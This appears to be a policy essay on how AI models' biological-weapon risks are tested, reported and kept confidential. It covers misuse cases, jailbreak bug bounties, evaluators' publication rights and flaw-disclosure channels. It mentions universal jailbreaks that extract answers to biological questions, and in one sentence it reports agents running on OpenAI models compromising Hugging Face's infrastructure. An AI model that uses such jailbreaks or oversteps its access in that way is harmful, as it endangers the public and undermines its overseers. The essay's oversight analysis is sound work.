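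Even for ChatGPT, the summaries don't make clear which model gave the answers. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, and Mediafax dates the most disturbing answers to early 2026. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that users have been asking since that summer. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so an answer from July came from a model older than GPT-5, and an answer from 2026 may have come from a newer one. Even in the months between, some answers may have come from GPT-5-mini.

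The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. SecureBio's refusal scores show the same trade-off, and wanting fewer refusals is not in itself careless. The reason for the lower rating would matter more, but The Decoder does not give one.

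OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, so the word "bioweapons" in headlines describes the smaller part of the total. The total includes only people OpenAI knew had asked, whether or not they received a usable answer. Pearl took the conversations for real use, but Mediafax adds that people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether some requests were genuine attempts or tests. Esvelt's conversations with ChatGPT would presumably look just as alarming to someone who found them in OpenAI's records without knowing who he was.

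OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, and no federal law required it to. The company told the Journal that it refers such questions to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger. In one case that Mediafax describes, ChatGPT gave detailed instructions for a poison and the user said something about killing their own parents. Such a remark is evidence of intent that no trial with volunteers could produce, but it may also have been a joke, fiction or a tester playing a part. OpenAI could hardly have known which it was without an investigation.

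Pearl thought that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. A developer's stored conversations cannot show whether he was right, because they cover only people who used a model, and nobody knows what those people would have found in a library. Hong and colleagues could make that kind of comparison because they had a group without models.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

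Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of many kinds of misuse. Its biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. All the scientists reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, and several hid who they were.

| Case | Version of Claude named | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
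|---|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of researchers, some of them working on a virus | None | Edited research documents; wrote much of the platform's code for redirecting questions | Blocked the first requests that Anthropic noticed |
| A researcher studying bird flu | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work off stronger models |
| A customer of a reseller, applying for a grant on poxviruses | Opus 5 | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Did not block it |
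| A researcher collecting and redesigning venoms | None | Helped build a collection and a design tool | Mostly let the work through |
| A researcher redesigning toxins | None | Helped with several projects and progress reports | Mostly let the work through |

Anthropic named the version of Claude in only two of the five cases, although no one else could have looked it up for all five. It did state that none involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic judges how much Claude helped partly by which version the researcher used. In the bird flu case, it estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical and noted that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 cannot do expert-level biology. Readers cannot apply the same reasoning to the two cases about venoms and toxins, because Anthropic did not name the version.

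The company's estimate also lacks a baseline. Nobody knows how far the bird flu researcher would have got without Claude, though thousands of messages over several weeks suggest that the researcher found it worth using. In the poxvirus case, Anthropic could measure that the application took an hour, but it did not report how long the scientist would have needed alone or whether the application was any good.

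Anthropic presents the bird flu case as evidence that its safeguards work, because they pushed the researcher onto weaker models. This reading is reasonable, and a complete block on the stronger models would be a real obstacle. But both this reading and Claude's offer of an older version to the reporters rest on the assumption that a weaker model's answers do little harm.

The three later cases reflect less well on Anthropic, which makes the report more credible. Anthropic explains that its filters aim to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, not to stop an expert working on new compounds that could become either a medicine or a poison. It concludes that developers should offer their most powerful biology models only to users they have checked. Anthropic already does this with Mythos, so the conclusion supports its business practice as well as public safety.

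The scientists' purpose remains unknown. Anthropic wrote that it does not assert that they intended harm, and it withheld their institutions and countries partly to protect them. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, although it named the virus in the first case. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security organisation, went further, calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The evidence Anthropic published shows research with more than one possible use, in some cases with state support, by people who were hiding from the company. Weber's comment implies that they were building weapons, which this evidence does not establish.

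The New York Times says Weber reviewed the report before its release. A review is a useful check on the report's reasoning, but it does not show that the conversations match the report's description of them. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the first case with the authorities and affected AI developers. They may be able to check parts of the case, but the public cannot.

### Who holds the records

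A user can keep a copy of a conversation, but normally only the developer can search all users' conversations. Everyone else depends on what the developer chooses to publish, what employees leak or what police find on a suspect's phone or computer. Police may also find materials, purchases and messages to other people, which can show whether anybody acted on an answer. They can usually tell from the device which app was used, but the app's name leaves doubt about which model gave the answer, just as it does in a scientist's warning.

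Each source also covers only selected cases. Anthropic chose its five cases as notable examples and warned that they are not typical. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Leaks come with no comparable count, and an employee who thinks the company is careless will naturally remember the worst conversations.

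The developer's own records also have gaps. Some business customers use services that keep no copy of what their users write, and part of the traffic in Anthropic's first case went through one of these. Nobody keeps central records of how people use open-weight models on their own computers. Published lists of misuse will therefore tend to feature the products of companies that monitor their users and report what they find. The five cases are good evidence that scientists used Claude in this way, but they cannot show that Claude attracts more of this work than its competitors do.

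A single platform can also draw on several developers' models. The platform in Anthropic's first case used another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse, so researchers using it could have received answers from either model without being able to tell which. Each company could see only the questions that reached its own model.

Users can name the wrong model even when they choose a well-known product. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding customers' questions to Claude and showing them the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, but it competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot check the count from its report. If the accusation is true, a scientist who got a dangerous answer from Kimi during those ten days might have unknowingly named the wrong model, and a share link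 would have shown the same wrong name. Gao and colleagues' statistical test might have detected the substitution, because anyone can download Kimi's open-weight models and compare their answers with those from Moonshot's service.

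## Why developers ask testers to keep results confidential

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its own models only if the developer gives them more access than ordinary customers have. Developers give some testers this access, usually on condition that they sign a confidentiality agreement, and the terms of that agreement determine much of what the public learns.

David Relman cited a confidentiality agreement when he declined to name the chatbot he had tested. The New York Times did not report why the company wanted the agreement. The company may have feared misuse or bad publicity, or it may give every consultant the same contract. Developers have been more open about some of their later dealings with testers, and their statements help in judging what information a good reason for secrecy would justify withholding.

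### What testers sign

OpenAI pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in its biological safeguards through bug bounties. The first, which it announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered only the ChatGPT agent model. It offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a universal jailbreak, here a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions. Entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications.

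OpenAI used the same wording in April 2026 for its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which had five questions. In July it turned this into an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Successful applicants still sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement does not state how long the agreement lasts or who could approve an exception, although the agreement itself may.

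The agreement covers "findings", which makes it much broader than a ban on publishing dangerous text. Read literally, it stops an entrant from even saying that a jailbreak worked. The result is the opposite of an anonymised one, because OpenAI announces which models are in scope but outsiders learn how a model did only if OpenAI chooses to tell them. A tester who would rather not sign has no obvious paid alternative, since OpenAI's separate *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks.

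Firms that evaluate models professionally have contracts too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by its reporters, that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly ask this of the firms they work with. The restriction's effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". An evaluator can still report a dangerous answer if the word covers only source code and training methods, but the developer can veto the whole report if it covers everything the evaluator learned through special access.

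SecureBio, the organisation behind *BioTIER*, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report, so approval is a realistic prospect. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

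A company can also let a tester share results with only some people. In 2023, Anthropic reportedly allowed Rocco Casagrande to brief the United States government on his findings while keeping the details from the public.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Anthropic has publicly given some reasons for confidentiality. Others are inferences from the terms developers ask for and what they stand to lose.

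| Reason | Stated or inferred | What it can justify withholding | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Anthropic has stated it | The dangerous text and the jailbreak | As long as they remain dangerous |
| Time to repair | Inferred | The jailbreak and, briefly, the name | Until the repair or a fixed deadline |
| An unreleased product | Inferred | The name | Until release, with a deadline in case there is none |
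| Results that do not fit the released version | Inferred | Nothing, if the tester gives the version and safeguards | No delay, beyond time for the developer to comment |
| Trade secrets | Anthropic has stated it; Reuters' sources attribute it to OpenAI too | Details of design and training | While rivals could still use them |
| Legal exposure | Inferred | Confidential legal advice | Indefinitely |
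| Willingness to grant deep access | Anthropic has stated it | What the tester could learn only from that access | As both sides agree beforehand |

### Misuse and repair

Anthropic said it could not publish everything about its safety work, partly because some of it would help malicious actors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Few critics would object to that reason in biology. Kevin Esvelt himself chose to withhold some of his chats. A working jailbreak is dangerous even if the text it produced is withheld, because other people can use it to ask their own questions.

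The case for withholding the system's name is weaker, because SecureBio's results suggest that an attacker could find a permissive chatbot without a scientist's tip. A developer could reply that a universal jailbreak is a special case, because one prompt gets around the safeguards on many subjects, and news that it exists for a particular model would show skilled people where to concentrate their efforts. That seems a fair reason to delay an announcement, but a poor one for permanent silence in OpenAI's case, because its $50,000 reward already shows skilled people which models it considers worth attacking.

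OpenAI describes its bounties as part of its work to strengthen safeguards. Allowing time for repairs would be a natural reason for the non-disclosure agreement, though OpenAI does not give it. A filter written in a hurry may miss variations of a jailbreak or block legitimate researchers, and the public is safer if the developer hears about the problem first.

This reason no longer applies once the developer has fixed the problem or had a reasonable time to do so. Repairs are rarely final, because a prompt that no longer works on GPT-5.5 may still work on its successor or on a competitor's model. This is the best argument for a longer silence, but it only justifies withholding the prompt and doesn't explain why the public should never learn that GPT-5.5 failed. NBC News made the same distinction in 2025 when it named the OpenAI models that had answered its reporters and withheld the prompt.

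### Unreleased models and outdated results

Pre-release testing is meant to find faults before the public is exposed to them. If every fault were publicized under the product's name, a developer would have a reason to test less or to hire less inquisitive testers. A company also has commercial reasons not to want a contractor to announce its next product.

Both arguments are weak after release, when customers can use the product and would want to know what testers found. But some models are never released and can still do damage. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's advanced models compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agreement to keep results confidential "until release" could keep findings about a cancelled or purely internal model secret forever, so a fixed date is better.

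METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that evaluators can publish useful information about unreleased models. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report itself.

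A developer may also object, often correctly, that a tester's results no longer describe the product on sale. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its released models have filters against prohibited cyber activity, whereas outside cyber evaluators and some early partners work with reduced safeguards. SecureBio similarly tested GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off. Publishing such a result under the product's name alone would mislead readers.

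Better labelling of results can address developers' concerns about publication. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published safety results that named each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both disclosed that they had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, and each added that its newest model had improved on the earlier ones. If two competitors could do this, a scientist who has kept a proper record should be able to as well.

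Developers can fairly answer that headlines drop such qualifications, as several summaries of the Wall Street Journal's investigation of ChatGPT did. But a developer can respond to a misleading headline by publishing its own explanation. Keeping the result confidential prevents readers from responding to it at all.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

The reason developers stress most seems to be protecting trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures discussed included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has kept the architecture of its models from outside evaluators because they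 may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

A chatbot's answer about a toxin reveals little about how its developer built the model, so trade secrecy is a bad reason to withhold the answer or the model's name. Evaluation conflicts with trade secrecy when the evaluator wants details of how the model was built. Someone judging whether a model's biological safeguards are adequate might want to know which scientific papers the developer removed from the training data, and so might a competitor. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

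Anthropic has openly defended one set of heavy redactions. In November 2026, METR reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

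His safety argument is plausible, but there was also a commercial argument for the same redactions, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares on the stock market. Outsiders cannot tell how much each argument influenced the decision. A reviewer who had seen the deleted passages could at least say whether the safety argument applied to all of them.

Evaluators take their own precautions against leaks. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that it keeps from most of its own staff. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works apart even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions address the fear that secrets will reach a rival through gossip or a stolen file, without restricting what an evaluator may conclude in public.

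It is easy to infer that fear of lawsuits is one reason developers ask for confidentiality. If a tester's report showed that a company had known before release that its chatbot would help plan an attack, a victim's lawyers would want to see it. A company might object that a tester's careless sentence could cost it a great deal in court even if the sentence were wrong, and that it would therefore commission fewer tests. Giving the company time to correct factual errors would meet that objection. A right to suppress accurate findings would protect the company at the expense of the people its product might harm. Anthropic asks for much less in its agreement with METR. The legal material it withholds is its privileged communications with its lawyers.

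### The price of access

The strongest argument for confidentiality is that testers would get less access without it. In Infobae and elsewhere, Anthropic described its arrangement as an exchange in which evaluators get deep access and the public gets their evidence and reasoned conclusions. A tester limited to the public app may miss an ability that the filters hide, or blame the model for behaviour that the app's instructions caused.

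Developers also decide whether to invite outside evaluators at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which sets out the practices of the large developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and lists their benefits as confirming safety claims, making the methods more robust and adding expertise. Evaluators who depend on being invited back have a reason to be tactful. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was an American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

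METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, acknowledged this pressure after investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report and gave feedback that led them to change its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

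That admission is more informative than a claim of complete independence would have been. It suggests that readers should worry more about evaluators softening a finding to please a developer than about them reversing it.

METR's other work supports this reading. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR used private material from Anthropic and still concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR staff member Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions in its GPT-5 evaluation covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. In both cases METR published its judgement without some of the evidence for it.

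Readers who trust the evaluator may accept a biological finding without all its evidence, since much of it would be too dangerous to publish. But they need to know that something is missing, and roughly what. Anthropic removed one incident from its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A review that Anthropic generated with Claude criticised the omission on the grounds that Anthropic could have described the incident without the sensitive details. Claude is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, but the suggestion is good, and Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

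Critics have asked for more outside scrutiny of biology in particular. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Mythos 5.1, objected that the company relied largely on subjective evidence about chemical and biological risk and had disclosed no independent assessment of the private data behind it. It proposed that an assessor see all the data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. SecureBio's current review of Anthropic's risk report is similar, but Anthropic must approve the published text.

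Changing how evaluators are funded might help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that the large developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on a single company's money. Evaluators would still depend on each developer for access to its unreleased models.

### Government institutes and models that need no permission

Government institutes often need developers' cooperation too, which can make it harder for them to publish what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute lost some opportunities for early access to models when the United States government stopped American developers from providing it. The Trump administration lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. An institute that relies on such access has reason to avoid quarrels with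 developers and their government.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's AI Safety Institute, recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default and publish enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising the Canadian proposal, gives examples of what evaluators should withhold: test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, similar material on cyberattacks, and insights about jailbreaks. The aim is to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of models' training data. The examples all concern content or method, and none concerns a model's name. The UK institute has also reported that evaluators discussed how to balance openness about methods against the risk that others would reproduce a dangerous capability, but did not settle the question.

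An institute that cannot name a model can publish an anonymised result, as RAND did in 2024 when it identified two models only by letters. This is better than publishing nothing. If an institute tested the same unnamed models every six months, the public would learn whether safeguards were improving across the industry. But users could not avoid the worst model, careful developers would share the blame with careless ones, and no company would have to answer for its own result. If a model is anonymised because it has not been released, the institute could agree at the start to publish the name on a set date.

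Evaluators don't need to negotiate with a developer to test a model that anyone can download. METR labels its published evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the first half of 2025 were partnerships, while those of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen had no company involvement. METR named the models in both groups, so an agreement with a developer doesn't always require anonymity. DeepSeek had no contract under which to request redactions, and no opportunity to correct mistakes or supply private evidence in its favour. A reader comparing a Chinese model with an American one may therefore be comparing an outsider's unedited findings with findings that the developer has reviewed.

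The European Union is preparing to require access to AI models by law. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed draft rules that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights (its learned parameters), its hosting infrastructure and anything else that the developer's employees can see. It argued that specifying this access would reduce the risk of long legal battles. A regulator with this power would not have to soften a report to keep its access, but it would still have to decide which findings to publish.

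### The promises of September 2026 and the terms that followed

In September 2026 the heads of two leading developers promised outside evaluators much more freedom to publish. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them a few days later, according to Reuters. Both promises concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to that of its staff. In a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

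Reuters' sources said that in private negotiations Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, though Anthropic's position had begun to shift by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It said it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

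A new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, so Anthropic has a good reason to ask to comment on the findings before publication. The evaluator's inexperience seems a weaker reason to give the company a veto, since the evaluator could print the company's objections next to the findings.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced three tiers of access the next day. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

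| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic has to approve the report |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR, subject to redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
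| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on using what employees say |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Selected models and tests of their behaviour | Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained. This makes excessive redactions embarrassing for Anthropic, but it does not let the public judge them, and it depends on METR being willing to criticise its host.

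Apollo's agreement with OpenAI addresses the suspicion that companies redact to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Requiring confirmation guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over information that may be known only to its employees.

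thezvi welcomed the four assessments but argued that they fell well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September. The pilots are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. By thezvi's account, OpenAI had accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whatever the merits of those dismissals, employees who remain may now be more cautious with assessors, and no clause about publication can recover what an employee decides not to mention.

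OpenAI could reply that it agreed to let METR examine its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) though no law required this, and that a pilot is a sensible way to learn which restrictions are necessary. Each side can check its view against what the assessors eventually publish.

Members of the United States Congress also asked Anthropic, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, whether it would publish METR's findings on three security incidents in full, and by what date. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and others signed in September includes independent evaluation among its four measures, but does not specify how evaluators should work or what they may publish.

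So far these gains have done little for biological testing. OpenAI's four assessments concern whether its models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would detect it if they didn't. Anthropic lets METR publish without approval, but not SecureBio, the biological specialist. Entrants in OpenAI's biological bounty still sign an agreement that covers their findings. If Relman had tested his chatbot on METR's terms, he could probably have named it while withholding the pathogen and the plan, and said publicly that he found the company's repairs inadequate.

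## Reporting a hazard to those who can act on it

A scientist who cannot publish a finding, or thinks it too dangerous to publish, can still tell the people who can fix the problem. Suppose a university virologist, testing a public chatbot in her own time, finds a wording that gets it to give dangerous advice about a pathogen. The same wording works on two competitors' chatbots, and she has no contract with any of the three developers. She could tell the first chatbot's developer, then the other two, then a government, and finally the public.

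### Telling the developer

The virologist has probably broken the chatbot's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading developers' terms prohibited much of this research, including jailbreaks, and let the companies close a researcher's account without giving a reason. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. Losing an account could also stop the rest of an AI researcher's work, which may depend on it.

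A developer could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond what they were allowed to do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues point out that security researchers have already faced action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They also give a less direct example from AI, in which OpenAI argued during its copyright dispute with The New York Times that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. Most testers are probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

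Legal uncertainty can suppress findings even if no company sues. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that their peers sometimes shared results only with close contacts, delayed disclosure, or chose safer subjects. These accounts came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they leave out anyone the risks had deterred altogether.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed the developer's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

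The value of such a promise depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves, and their safe harbours covered only traditional security research. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. These policies may have changed since then.

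An attacker could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on a person's conduct, which the person might have to justify in court afterwards. That works well enough for lawsuits, but a developer that sees a stranger asking about a pathogen has to decide at once whether to block the account. They also make a suggestion that suits biology better, which is to let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own keys, and take responsibility for any misuse.

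The usual 90-day period also fits software better than biology, because dangerous instructions remain dangerous after a chatbot stops giving them. The virologist could therefore agree to release the models' names and the test dates after 90 days, but keep the answers and the wording confidential for longer.

A safe harbour of this kind would give David Relman little protection. The company would promise to waive its terms of service and usage policies, but the proposal does not mention any separate confidentiality agreement that a hired tester has signed.

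### One report for several developers

The virologist's finding affects three companies, and telling one may not help the others. The topic SecureBio withheld suggests that a weakness in how models handle biological information can exist across the industry.

Computer security has long had organisations that pass a report to every affected company. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a similar process for AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, because people were reporting AI flaws ad hoc. Participants in a 2024 workshop then called for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and others developed these ideas in a 2025 paper, and the FLARE-AI website followed in 2026.

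For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accept anonymous reports, nine offer a way to make reports public, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The table shows six of the systems that the virologist might consider.

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Coordination with others | Public disclosure |
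|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability form | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | No | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
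| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | Yes | No | Yes |

A dangerous answer about a pathogen is more likely to count as harmful content than as a security vulnerability. Google sends reports of harmful content to separate channels. OpenAI's content form seems the natural place for such a report, but it has none of the three features. The overall counts therefore make reporting look easier than it would be for a biologist.

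A "yes" for coordination means only that the organisation has a process for it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, so the virologist should not assume that the other two companies will hear about her finding.

FLARE-AI lets her write one report for all of them. She would answer its first three questions by saying that the flaw has not caused harm, that someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. The website would then show her the questions for vulnerabilities. She has to complete only about six fields but can fill in up to 30. The software produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' computers can read, and suggests where to send it.

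If she selects a model, the software adds its developer to the suggested recipients, along with any relevant security bodies and incident databases. She can remove recipients, or download the report without sending it to anyone. A report that mentioned only "a leading chatbot" would not reach the right company, so a scientist who withholds the model's name from the public still has to give it to somebody.

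Much of this is still a plan. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release on 1 July, when the website was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried early versions with real flaws they had found, which helped improve the form. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

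One of its connections is to the CERT Coordination Center, which Carnegie Mellon runs. Specialists there review reports and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. Lauren McIlvenny, who works at the university and advised the project, said that a person who spots a problem in one model is not looking across all the others. That is a good argument for a coordinator. However, CERT's expertise is in computer security, and it would probably need a biologist's help to judge how dangerous the virologist's finding was.

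### What to leave out of a biological report

FLARE-AI has no special procedure for biology. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the website rejects it and directs the user to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. A report about a pathogen goes through the ordinary form, which has fields for explaining how to reproduce the flaw and for uploading evidence. A user who filled them in and accepted every suggested recipient could send a working jailbreak to several organisations at once, any of which might leak it.

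The designers have reduced some of this risk. The website does not store reports by default, and the paper describes access controls that would give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. These controls do not determine who at each company should read a report about a pathogen, or ensure that this person has any training in biology.

Child-safety experts who advised the project suggested sending the evidence to a specialised authority and a separate, cleaned-up report through FLARE-AI. The virologist could do much the same. Her general report would describe the subject broadly and include the identifying record but not the conversation. She would then ask each developer for a secure way to send the conversation to someone qualified to read it.

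### What developers tell one another

Large developers also have a private channel. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's six member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share certain safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information covered: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons. All three could be relevant to biology, and the virologist's jailbreak belongs to the first.

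She could not submit it herself, because the agreement restricts sharing to members. She would have to tell one member and hope that it told the others. If one of the three chatbots was xAI's Grok or a Chinese open-weight model, its developer would not be part of the agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and detecting misuse, but not warning the public. The restriction is useful because a company would be slow to admit a weakness if a rival could advertise it. But it also means that an entire industry could know which model had failed without the public finding out.

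Outsiders learn very little about what members share through the channel. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses. The update does not give the number of reports, name a model that had failed or describe a repair. Outsiders cannot check the Forum's claim in May that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", though it may well be true.

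The Forum could publish more without exposing anything dangerous. Each year it could report how many biological jailbreaks members had shared, how many worked on more than one company's models, and how long developers took to fix them. It could do this without printing a prompt or even naming a developer.

The Forum distinguishes this voluntary sharing from formal reports to governments, and argues that sharing should not automatically create a duty to report, because it expects companies would then share less. The concern is reasonable for early warnings, many of which turn out to be false alarms. But the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and under its approach regulators would also depend on what those companies chose to tell them.

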